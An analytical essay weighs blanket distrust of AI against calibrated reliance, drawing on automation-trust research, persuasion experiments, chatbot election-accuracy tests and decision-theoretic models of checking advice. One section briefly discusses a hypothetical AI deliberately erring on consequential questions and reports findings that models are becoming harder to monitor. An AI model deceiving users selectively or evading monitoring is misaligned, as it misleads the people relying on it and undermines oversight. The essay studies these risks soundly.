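# Is Blanket Distrust of AI Systems a Sound Safety Strategy?

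## What does it mean to distrust AI across the board?

Blanket distrust of AI means treating the output of all AI systems with the same suspicion, whatever the system, task or track record. A person can practise it by never using AI, an employer or school by banning it, and a cautious professional by using it but giving less weight to, or re-checking, everything it produces. The usual motive is safety. AI systems make mistakes, users often cannot tell in advance which outputs contain them, and a single rule saves people from having to judge each system. Whether the rule makes outcomes safer depends partly on how good people's judgment is without AI and whether they obey the rule. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied parts of the problem for decades, first with autopilots and factory controllers and more recently with chatbots and diagnostic tools.

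Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had this problem with AI Consult, a tool it gave its clinicians in February 2024. The tool used a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to comment on a patient's notes when the clinician pressed a button. Penda's quality team then audited 100 randomly selected cases and scored each output from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 outputs scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3; one visit had too little documentation to assess. The team judged none of the outputs unsafe. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the auditors noted many cases in which a clinician did not act on correct, usable advice. These results call for some caution because Penda audited its own tool, and several of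 the paper's authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model for the tool's next version. Finding no unsafe outputs among 99 also does not rule out a true rate of up to about 3%.

Penda relaunched the tool in January 2025 so that it ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose and took it for a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking the heart because the heart rate was high. Njeri listened, heard a whoosh and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. She finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says they are seldom wrong. Clinical officers like Njeri, who hold a three-year diploma, often face complex decisions with no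 senior colleague to consult, as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the paper's randomised trial at 16 Kenyan facilities, a panel of physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans, but the trial did not find evidence that patients fared better.

### Three forms of blanket distrust

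Suppose the managers of such a clinic decide, on principle, to distrust the assistant. They could switch it off, which is a form of refusal, where nobody uses the AI, by choice or because of a ban. They could choose uniform discounting, where the assistant stays on but clinicians treat every alert as a weak hint, with the same small influence on the decision whether it concerns an infant's heart rate or a gap in the notes. Or they could require uniform checking, where a clinician verifies every item before acting on any of it. The team may see five or six patients an hour, so time spent checking would leave less time for consultations.

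Refusal, discounting and uniform checking have to be assessed with different evidence, so a finding against one does not necessarily count against another. Assessing refusal requires comparing people working alone with people working alongside the AI, and finding out whether people under a ban actually stop using it. Experiments on advice-taking are more relevant to discounting. They are a poor guide to refusal because the participants have the advice in front of them. Uniform checking depends on whether the checker can recognise an error. A checker who cannot will follow the same wrong advice as a colleague who never checks, and will take longer to do so. If clinicians do worse with an AI tool switched off, for example, that counts against refusal but not against keeping the tool and verifying each alert.

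### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

Distrust is something people feel or think, whereas refusing, discounting and checking are things they do. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust many later researchers adopted, describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is acting on a system's output. Lee and See connect the two through a sequence in which beliefs about the system lead to an attitude, then an intention, then an action. Other factors can interrupt this sequence at any step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

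Conversely, people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, warns that users can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, which doesn't show whether they follow it when they should. A survey in which most staff say they distrust AI is therefore weak evidence of how they use it. Safety depends on how they use it, because a clinician's decision affects the patient whatever the clinician thinks of the software.

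*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance behaviourally, as the probability that a decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation. It separates this from the person's ability to distinguish between situations, much as signal detection theory separates a general readiness to say yes from the ability to tell cases apart. Losses can come from relying too much or too little, or from failing to distinguish between situations. A clinician might follow an AI assistant's advice about as often as its accuracy warrants, but follow it for the wrong patients. Blanket distrust makes people less likely to follow AI advice, but it doesn't help them choose which advice to follow, except perhaps by leading them to check it.

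### From misuse and disuse to calibrated reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on automation that predates today's AI. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is neglect or under-use. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard for the effects on the people who work with it. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these often occur because whoever set the alarm threshold ignored how rare the dangerous condition is. On this account, people who ignore a machine may be responding to how it was built rather than acting on a general prejudice against machines.

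Lee and See tied both the misuse and the disuse of automation to trust. Their example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not intervene as the ship drifted off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. They call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and they describe two further properties, resolution and specificity. Trust has poor resolution when a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust. It has low specificity when it attaches to the system as a whole rather than to particular functions and moments. Blanket distrust arguably scores as low as possible on both. Someone who distrusts every system equally will be right about a bad one, but their distrust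 is not a response to its flaws.

A wary temperament does not clearly make people better at catching automation failures. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust better to what a system can and cannot do, though they say this needs more study. This is one result under one condition, so it is weak evidence.

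For AI advice, researchers usually start from two facts about each case: whether the advice was right, and whether the person followed it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Calibrated reliance, which many papers call "appropriate reliance", means relying on a system to the extent that it is reliable on the case at hand, so that decisions fall as often as possible into the cells for correct reliance and correct rejection. Refusal puts every case in the right-hand column. Its only appeal is that it eliminates over-reliance completely, but it also rejects all the right advice.

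The table has a gap, however. If Njeri had already decided to listen to the infant's heart before an alert told her to, an observer could not say whether she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can infer reliance from the outcome when a person's first decision matches the advice. For this reason, 10 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a pair of measures that count only disagreements. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they hold firm when they start out right and the AI is wrong. A clinician who never changes her mind scores 100% on relative self-reliance and zero on relative AI reliance, and one who always gives way scores the reverse, so either score alone can make a fixed habit look like good judgment. Raees and Papangelis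 also found that 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices and about a third simulated the AI, so the results may not apply to professionals using real tools.

Nobody should expect perfect scores on both. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, observe that a person who could always tell right advice from wrong would hardly need the advice, and they regard full appropriate reliance as a theoretical aim. Calibrated reliance is therefore a matter of degree. They add that whether over-reliance or under-reliance does more harm depends on the context. The table does not reflect this, because it counts a missed heart defect and an unnecessary second look as one error each.

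### Measuring how far advice moves people

Measures that count changes of mind need a record of what the person thought beforehand. The standard way to get one is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the "judge", makes a first estimate, then sees an estimate from an advisor, who may be a person or an algorithm, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the participant moves:

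weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 430 km. The weight of advice is (430 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted it fully. On average, people give advice a weight below 0.5. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so it can't measure how much the participant relied on the advice.

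In terms of weight of advice, uniform discounting means applying one low weight to all AI advice. With a constant weight of 0.3, a person who first estimates 400 km and receives advice of 500 km settles on 430 km. If the true distance is 500 km, the person's error falls from 100 km to 70 km, when full adoption would have reduced it to zero. If the true distance is 400 km, discounting adds an error of 30 km, when full adoption would have added 100 km. Discounting thus reduces the harm from bad advice and the benefit from good advice by the same proportion. Whether it helps overall depends on how often each kind of advice occurs, which the weight of advice can't show because its formula doesn't include the true answer.

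Many decisions, such as a clinician's choice whether to refer an infant to a specialist, don't allow people to move partway towards the AI's advice. For these, researchers often use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the AI's advice.

### Can a person trust and distrust the same system?

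Lee and See put trust and distrust on one scale, where distrust is trust that falls short of what the system can do. If they are right, making people more distrustful must make them less trusting, and they will probably ignore some good advice as a result. Other researchers hold that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, so a person can be high on both. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue from this that preventing over-reliance takes an ability to find reasons not to rely on a system, not just a lack of willingness to rely on it. They hold that blind distrust merely leads to disuse, while a measured amount of distrust can coexist with trust and keep it in check.

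The evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions comes largely from questionnaires. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 participants watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them on the field's most common trust scale, which has seven positively worded items and five negatively worded ones. A model with two factors, trust and distrust, fitted the answers acceptably, while a single-factor model fitted poorly. *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) relays an objection from Schoorman and colleagues that little is gained by separating trust and distrust if they are opposites, and that researchers on distrust have merely reversed the wording of trust questions. This objection is serious because the second factor may reflect the wording rather than a second attitude, and the questionnaire data alone cannot rule that out.

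*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete example of how trust and distrust can coexist. A person may trust a system on the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it on others, so the distrust is selective. This example does not strictly require treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, since Lee and See's functional specificity, which allows a different level of trust for each function, would describe it equally well.

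"Healthy distrust", as Paaßen and colleagues define it, also differs from blanket distrust because it is selective. It is a careful or negative stance, part reasoned and part felt, towards a particular use of AI in a particular social setting. Their main example is a health insurer that raises premiums or declines cover using a system that scores a person's risk of future illness. Even if the scores are accurate and independent agencies have certified the system, the customer has grounds for distrust because the insurer profits from overestimating risk. The two-by-two table doesn't cover this worry, which is about whose interests the output serves rather than whether it is correct.

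Distrust of an AI system has to rest on something the doubter does trust. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis trusts her own experience with that disease, and a computer scientist with no medical training may doubt it because of an artefact in the image. Paaßen and colleagues draw on Wittgenstein's point that one can doubt anything, but not everything at the same time, and they reject general distrust as unworkable in practice. They accept that healthy distrust may delay useful systems, but argue that the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft justifies the delay for many current uses. They also concede that a person may have good reasons for distrust but be unable to act on them, for instance where workplace rules require staff to follow the output.

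## What is the strongest case for distrusting every AI system?

Selective distrust depends on people noticing when an AI system is wrong, or at least likely to be. Defenders of blanket distrust can argue that most people can't do this reliably, so a rule that doesn't require it is safer. Four arguments support this view: people follow wrong advice, AI systems still make errors that users struggle to see, a persuasive system may work against its user, and trust may be the wrong attitude to take towards a machine.

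### People follow wrong advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's track record. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an assistant built on a large language model, and answered again. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. On the first four questions, the assistant was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, which was the test, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

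In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, one they had been unsure about, 95% switched to the assistant's answer if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of unsure people would switch by chance, so even the worst assistant had some influence. In the second experiment, participants got no feedback, and the three rates were 90%, 88% and 89%. The assistant's record made no difference to people who couldn't see it.

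The third experiment was a harder test of persuasion. The researchers assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not, and chose as the fifth question one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average). Every assistant now argued for the wrong answer, whatever its record. Among students who had a full conversation with the assistant, these shares gave up their correct answer:

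| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| **Student learned the correct answers** | 67% | 21% |
| **Student did not learn them** | 38% | 48% |

Nearly half of these students (48%) abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of, at the urging of an assistant that had been wrong every time. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so it doesn't suggest that a bad record makes an assistant more persuasive.

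The 67% figure arguably strengthens the case for blanket distrust even more. These students had feedback and sensibly concluded that the assistant was reliable, which led them to give up the right answer on the one question where it was wrong. A student who ignored all AI advice would have kept the right answer. Matching reliance to a system's record protects people from a bad system, but not from a good system's occasional mistakes.

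Wrong advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. They were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose details so minor that the model almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the second experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

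Marcoccia and colleagues also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so a guess was worth making only if it was more likely right than wrong. In the second experiment, participants with these incentives consulted the AI slightly less (4.93 times out of six, down from 5.44) and got 17% of the answers right, up from 10%, but still declined only 2% of the questions. In the third, reminding participants of the stakes before every question raised the share they declined from 2% to 8% with AI available and from 32% to 41% without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on screen unprompted. With no money at stake, participants who saw it declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% among those who saw none.

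The best reply is that people can learn which systems to distrust if they find out how the advice turned out. In the third of Jones and colleagues' experiments, students with feedback followed the always-wrong assistant only 21% of the time, a rate that narrowly missed being significantly above chance. Most of them learned to ignore that assistant after four mistakes, without any general rule against AI. But Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and that the outcome of financial or career advice may take years to appear or have several possible causes. The reply therefore works where results are quick and clear, which they aren't in much everyday use.

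Blanket distrust may also be hard to practice. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but participants followed wrong advice anyway, though warnings might work better in other settings. If people are this easily swayed by advice in front of them, they may also fail to keep a resolution to discount or check it. In the last experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, advice affected even people who had not requested it. Human credulity is therefore a better reason to refuse AI advice, which keeps it out of sight, than to discount or check all of it.

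### Errors persist and are hard to see

Neither set of experiments can show how often AI advice is wrong in practice, because both teams arranged for it to be wrong. The expected loss from following or ignoring advice depends heavily on that frequency. Questions about voting rules are a more realistic test, since each has an official answer and a mistake can make someone lose their vote. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), in October 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of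 date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter into, for instance, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Anthropic's chatbot Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who didn't already know the deadline would have had little reason to doubt such a specific and plausible date. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), which covers the same study, reports that in many cases the chatbots gave biased or inaccurate information with a confidence that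 made it more misleading.

These figures count against trusting chatbots on elections, but error rates varied widely among the seven chatbots in the voting test. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one time in ten. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. The nonprofit concluded that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic objected that part of the research used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from that interface with those from the website and found them similar.

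With differences of this size, a voter who treats all seven chatbots alike will doubt the best of them too much or the worst too little. A defender of blanket distrust can respond that ordinary users don't know the ranking, and that a ranking soon goes out of date. Microsoft, for example, says it has already improved Copilot's answers about elections. These are good reasons to be cautious about any chatbot that nobody has tested recently on the kind of question being asked, but not to ignore test results once they exist.

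How much people lose by distrusting AI also depends on what they would do without it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, who asks what the alternative is, given that most voters won't spend hours researching their options at a county office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an internet search over AI, but says that AI tools are becoming more accurate. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. Their failures in the remaining quarter have to be compared with those of search engines, which also make mistakes.

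*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a more direct comparison. In its trials, 2,858 people in the UK rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false claims fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. This held even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive. The trials used short sessions and a handful of models, and measured knowledge of political issues, where one wrong detail matters less than it does in a voter registration deadline.

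An official election website is a better source for a deadline than a chatbot, and checking it takes little time. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) recommends using AI tools to complement official voter information, not to replace it. A voter who distrusts every chatbot therefore loses almost nothing by looking elsewhere for a deadline. The loss is greater for questions with no official answer that is easy to find, because the person may fall back on a guess or on a search engine of similar accuracy.

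### A persuasive system may not be on its user's side

A system that pursued goals other than its user's could also make errors deliberately, answering harmless questions accurately and getting the ones that mattered wrong. Its record would then be a poor guide to its next answer. Students in Jones and colleagues' third experiment faced a similar situation. The assistant they had learned to rely on had instructions to argue for a falsehood at the end, and 67% of them went along with it.

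In AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with growing autonomy, will always behave as intended. Recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing, show that they sometimes don't. AISI tests advanced models before their release, and its results indicate that many of the properties that let people catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than it anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that oversight matters all the more because nobody has solved the problem of making these systems reliably do what people intend. Nobody can currently guarantee users that a chatbot won't deceive them, though this evidence doesn't show that the average chatbot does.

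Users who talk to a deliberately misleading AI system are unlikely to detect the deception. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who had dealt with the always-wrong assistant knew that it was often wrong but could not tell why. They rated honest error and deliberate instructions to mislead almost equally as explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Language models are also more persuasive than most people. In the fourth experiment, participants ended up with a language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time.

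If people cannot distinguish a good argument from a manipulative one, perhaps they should stop weighing arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a policy of this kind in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding the book obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other fringe authors, who were equally convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe, however good an opposing argument sounds. The policy also suits a reader facing a chatbot that can argue fluently for almost anything, though the essay isn't about AI.

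Alexander justifies the policy in terms of Bayes' rule, which tells people how far evidence should change their beliefs. For an argument in favour of some claim, the rule is:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance it convinces if the claim is true / chance it convinces if the claim is false)

If false arguments convince people as often as true ones, the ratio of those rates is 1, and how convincing an argument feels should not change a person's odds that it is true.

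The experiments by Jones and colleagues allow a rough check of this premise, if we count a change of answer as being convinced. On the final questions of the first experiment, which participants had been unsure about, assistants succeeded 76% of the time when they argued for the truth and 82% when they argued for a falsehood. The difference is not significant, so the fraction is close to 1, as Alexander supposes. It was higher on the opening questions, which participants had answered with great confidence and where the assistant had no track record yet. On those questions, across the first two experiments, assistants succeeded 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones. That makes the fraction about 1.5, which would turn even odds into a probability of 60%. Persuasiveness thus seems to be some evidence of truth when people already know something about the subject, and little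 or none when they don't.

Alexander draws a similar boundary. He usually trusts his own reasoning, except when it comes to "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about", but he thinks less educated people should be more guarded. He also admits that people who never accept a strange-sounding conclusion will keep whatever false beliefs they began with, and that in some circles it sounds strange to say astrology doesn't work. He thinks people who do follow arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

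Alexander ignores arguments he cannot assess and relies on experts instead, so he doesn't distrust everyone. Someone who treated AI the same way would refuse to let a chatbot talk them into something, but would still use evidence of how often it has been right on similar questions. Test results of that kind don't depend on how eloquent any particular answer is. They could still mislead if a system behaved well during testing and badly afterwards, and this is where the worry about monitoring is strongest.

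Some forms of blanket distrust may also fail to protect people from a hostile system. Uniform checking requires an ability to assess answers that users may lack. Uniform discounting fails because a system can exaggerate its advice to offset the discount. In the earlier example, a person starts at 400 km and always moves 30% of the way towards the advice. To move that person to 500 km, a system could advise 733 km, because 30% of the 333 km difference is 100 km. In practice people may reject such an extreme figure, but they would then be judging the advice on its content rather than discounting it uniformly.

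Refusing to trust AI protects a person from being persuaded by a chatbot. It gives less protection against agents, which act on computer systems and may be working for somebody else. Doubting what an agent writes doesn't prevent it from deleting a file, so the remedy is to limit what agents are allowed to do.

### Is trust the wrong attitude to a machine?

Some writers object to trusting AI for reasons that don't depend on its accuracy. In *In AI We Trust* (2020), the philosopher Mark Ryan argued that AI cannot be trusted the way people trust one another. Accounts that tie trust to feeling require the trusted party to have emotions, and accounts that tie it to obligation require the trusted party to be able to bear responsibility for its actions. AI systems meet neither requirement. They do satisfy a third account, which defines trust as a rational prediction of what the other party will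 do, but Ryan considers this reliance, not trust. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson similarly argued in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018) that trust is a relationship between peers. Both worry that talk of trusting a machine can divert attention from the responsibility of the people who build and use it.

Even if Ryan and Bryson are right, it doesn't follow that people should avoid relying on AI. A nurse doesn't trust a thermometer the way she trusts a colleague, but she has good reason to act on its reading. Part of the disagreement is about what "trust" means. Lee and See's definition requires neither emotion nor responsibility, so it can apply to a machine. If it is a mistake to expect goodwill from a machine, it seems equally mistaken to suspect it of bad faith. On that view, people should replace both trust and distrust with an estimate of how reliable the system is for the task.

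The objection would matter more for safety if mistaken attitudes caused people to follow wrong advice. Jones and colleagues found mixed evidence of this. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, which suggests that people respond to software in ways that make more sense between humans. However, in their fourth experiment, 94% of the participants who had talked to a language model correctly identified it as AI afterwards, and they had followed its advice more than other participants followed a human adviser's. Mistaking the machine for a person therefore cannot explain most of its influence.

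Participants' attitudes also didn't match their behaviour in the second experiment. Without feedback, they rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed the two almost equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may have been aware that the bad assistant was unreliable, but too weakly for it to affect what they did. Alternatively, participants may have inferred their opinion of the assistant from how often they had agreed with it. On either explanation, persuading people to stop using the word "trust" might barely change how much they rely on AI.

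## When is a person better off ignoring advice?

Some participants in the experiments on persuasive chatbots gave up a correct answer because of the advice. Advice is a form of evidence, and in 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an ideal reasoner. Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks each one is. If someone does better, on average, by ignoring an adviser, one of the theorem's assumptions must be false in their case.

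### Why free advice can't hurt an ideal reasoner

Suppose a clinician has to decide whether each of 1,000 patients needs a specialist. On her own she is right 70% of the time, and an AI is right 85% of the time. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the AI gets wrong. These accuracies are invented, and real ones vary between tasks. On average they produce the following results:

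| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician is right** | 595 | 105 |
| **Clinician is wrong** | 255 | 45 |

Without the AI, she gets 700 cases right. Suppose she can see its answers without spending time or money, and knows how accurate she and the AI each are. In the 640 cases where they agree, the shared answer is right 93% of the time, so she keeps it. In the 360 where they disagree, her answer is right only 29% of the time, so she switches. That gives her 850 right answers, the same as always following the AI.

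If the AI were right only 60% of the time, she would do best to keep her own answer whenever they disagreed. Her total would stay at 700, so the advice would neither help nor hurt her. An AI that was right only 15% of the time would be as useful as one that was right 85% of the time, because she could do the opposite of what it advised.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's general proof, which compares two quantities:

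value of deciding now = the highest value any single act has, averaged over everything the adviser might say

value of hearing the advice first = the value of the best act for each thing the adviser might say, averaged over all of them

In the example these are 0.70 and 0.85 right answers per case. The second can't be smaller than the first, because the reasoner could choose the same act whatever the adviser said. It is larger only if some possible advice would change the decision. Before Good, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

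The expectation in the theorem is based on the reasoner's own probabilities, so someone with false beliefs about an adviser can expect to benefit from the advice but end up worse off for following it.

### Where the proof fails for real people

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that the proof assumes that the evidence is free, that obtaining it doesn't alter the situation, and that the reasoner is certain she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. He illustrates the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it works.

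People need time to read advice and more time to check it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) models agents who must spend effort on each piece of evidence they process, and who therefore stop once they have enough. Ignoring further evidence can be their best policy even when that evidence would be informative.

People also misjudge how much advice should change their minds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines "correlation neglect", the habit of treating an AI's advice as independent of what one already knows when both rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, then sees a lab result that is six times as likely if the patient has it. The odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. An AI that has seen only the same lab result then flags the disease. If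 the doctor counts the flag as new evidence of equal strength, the odds become 36:9, or 80%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, the AI's advice has led the doctor to treat the patient when the evidence doesn't justify it.

In the model of Amin and colleagues, advice does harm when the loss from double-counting shared evidence exceeds the value of what the AI adds. If the person and the AI share little evidence, even a person who double-counts gains from the advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person worse off and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, the decision is always better left to the person alone or, once the AI is good enough, to the AI alone. Ignoring advice can protect people from their own faulty reasoning, although finding out what the AI based its advice on would address the mistake directly.

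A person who has read advice also may not always be able to act as they would have without it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes you would choose unaided and puts $1 in it. Somebody who saw this offers you a note naming the box, and you think the note is 90% likely to be right. If you leave it unread, you can expect to win the dollar. If you read it, you will take the box it names, and your expected winnings will be only 90 cents. (This assumes causal decision theory, on which people choose according to what their acts would bring about.) Arguably, you do worse because once you have read the note, you can't tell which box you would have picked without it.

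The example is contrived, but something similar may happen with AI. In the experiments on film details, participants who saw an unrequested AI answer almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They were free to disregard the answer, but perhaps could no longer recover the judgment they would have made without it. Writing down an answer before looking at the AI's reduces this risk.

### Discounting, following and checking

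For yes-or-no decisions, the closest equivalent of uniform discounting is to follow the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of the case. If that share is *w*, the clinician gets 700 + 150*w* cases right. Tossing a coin whenever the two disagree makes *w* one half and gives 775 correct cases. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows that, in general, a coin toss on disagreements yields the average of the two accuracies. This kind of discounting beats refusal when the AI is more accurate than the clinician, but it can't beat following the AI every time.

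The clinician can do better if she has some way of finding out who is right, such as a further test. Suppose she checks only the disagreements and settles a share *q* of them correctly:

right answers = 595 + 360*q*

If she settles 90% of the disagreements correctly, she gets 919 answers right in total, compared with 850 if she always follows the AI. The AI is right in 255 of the 360 disagreements, or about 71%, so she must settle more than that share correctly to gain from judging them herself. Below that, she would do better to accept the AI's answer.

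She needs 360 checks to go from 850 right answers to 919, or about five checks for each additional right answer. The checking is worthwhile only if one more right answer is worth the effort of about five checks. She also has to form her own view of all 1,000 cases to know where she and the AI disagree.

Checking every case would add the 640 on which she and the AI agree. If she always adopted the verdict of a 90% accurate check, she would get 900 cases right, 19 fewer than if she checked only the disagreements, and she would do nearly three times as many checks. The shared answers are already right 93% of the time, so the check would overturn more right answers than wrong ones. A more accurate check, or one that she let overrule a shared answer only on strong evidence, could correct some of the 45 errors they share.

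### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The clinician and the AI may have learned from the same textbooks, and some cases are hard for everybody. If *h* and *a* are their error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then:

chance both are wrong = *ha* + *r* × √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *a*(1 − *a*))

Correlation leaves the totals for refusal, coin-tossing and always following at 700, 775 and 850. It changes how much the clinician can gain by checking disagreements:

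| Correlation of errors | Disagreements | Share she must settle correctly to beat always following | Right answers if she settles 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 425 | 68% | 945 |
| 0 | 360 | 71% | 919 |
| 0.3 | 262 | 79% | 880 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 88% | 854 |
| 0.64 | 150 | 100% | 835 |

A correlation of 0.64 is the highest these accuracies allow. At that level, the clinician is wrong whenever the AI is wrong. The AI is therefore right in every disagreement, so checking can only introduce mistakes.

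As the correlation rises, agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. At 0.3, the two share 94 errors rather than 45, and the answers they agree on are right only 87% of the time. Checking every case would then give 900 right answers, compared with 880 from checking only disagreements, provided the check isn't prone to the same errors. This favours uniform checking, although the 20 extra right answers require 738 extra checks.

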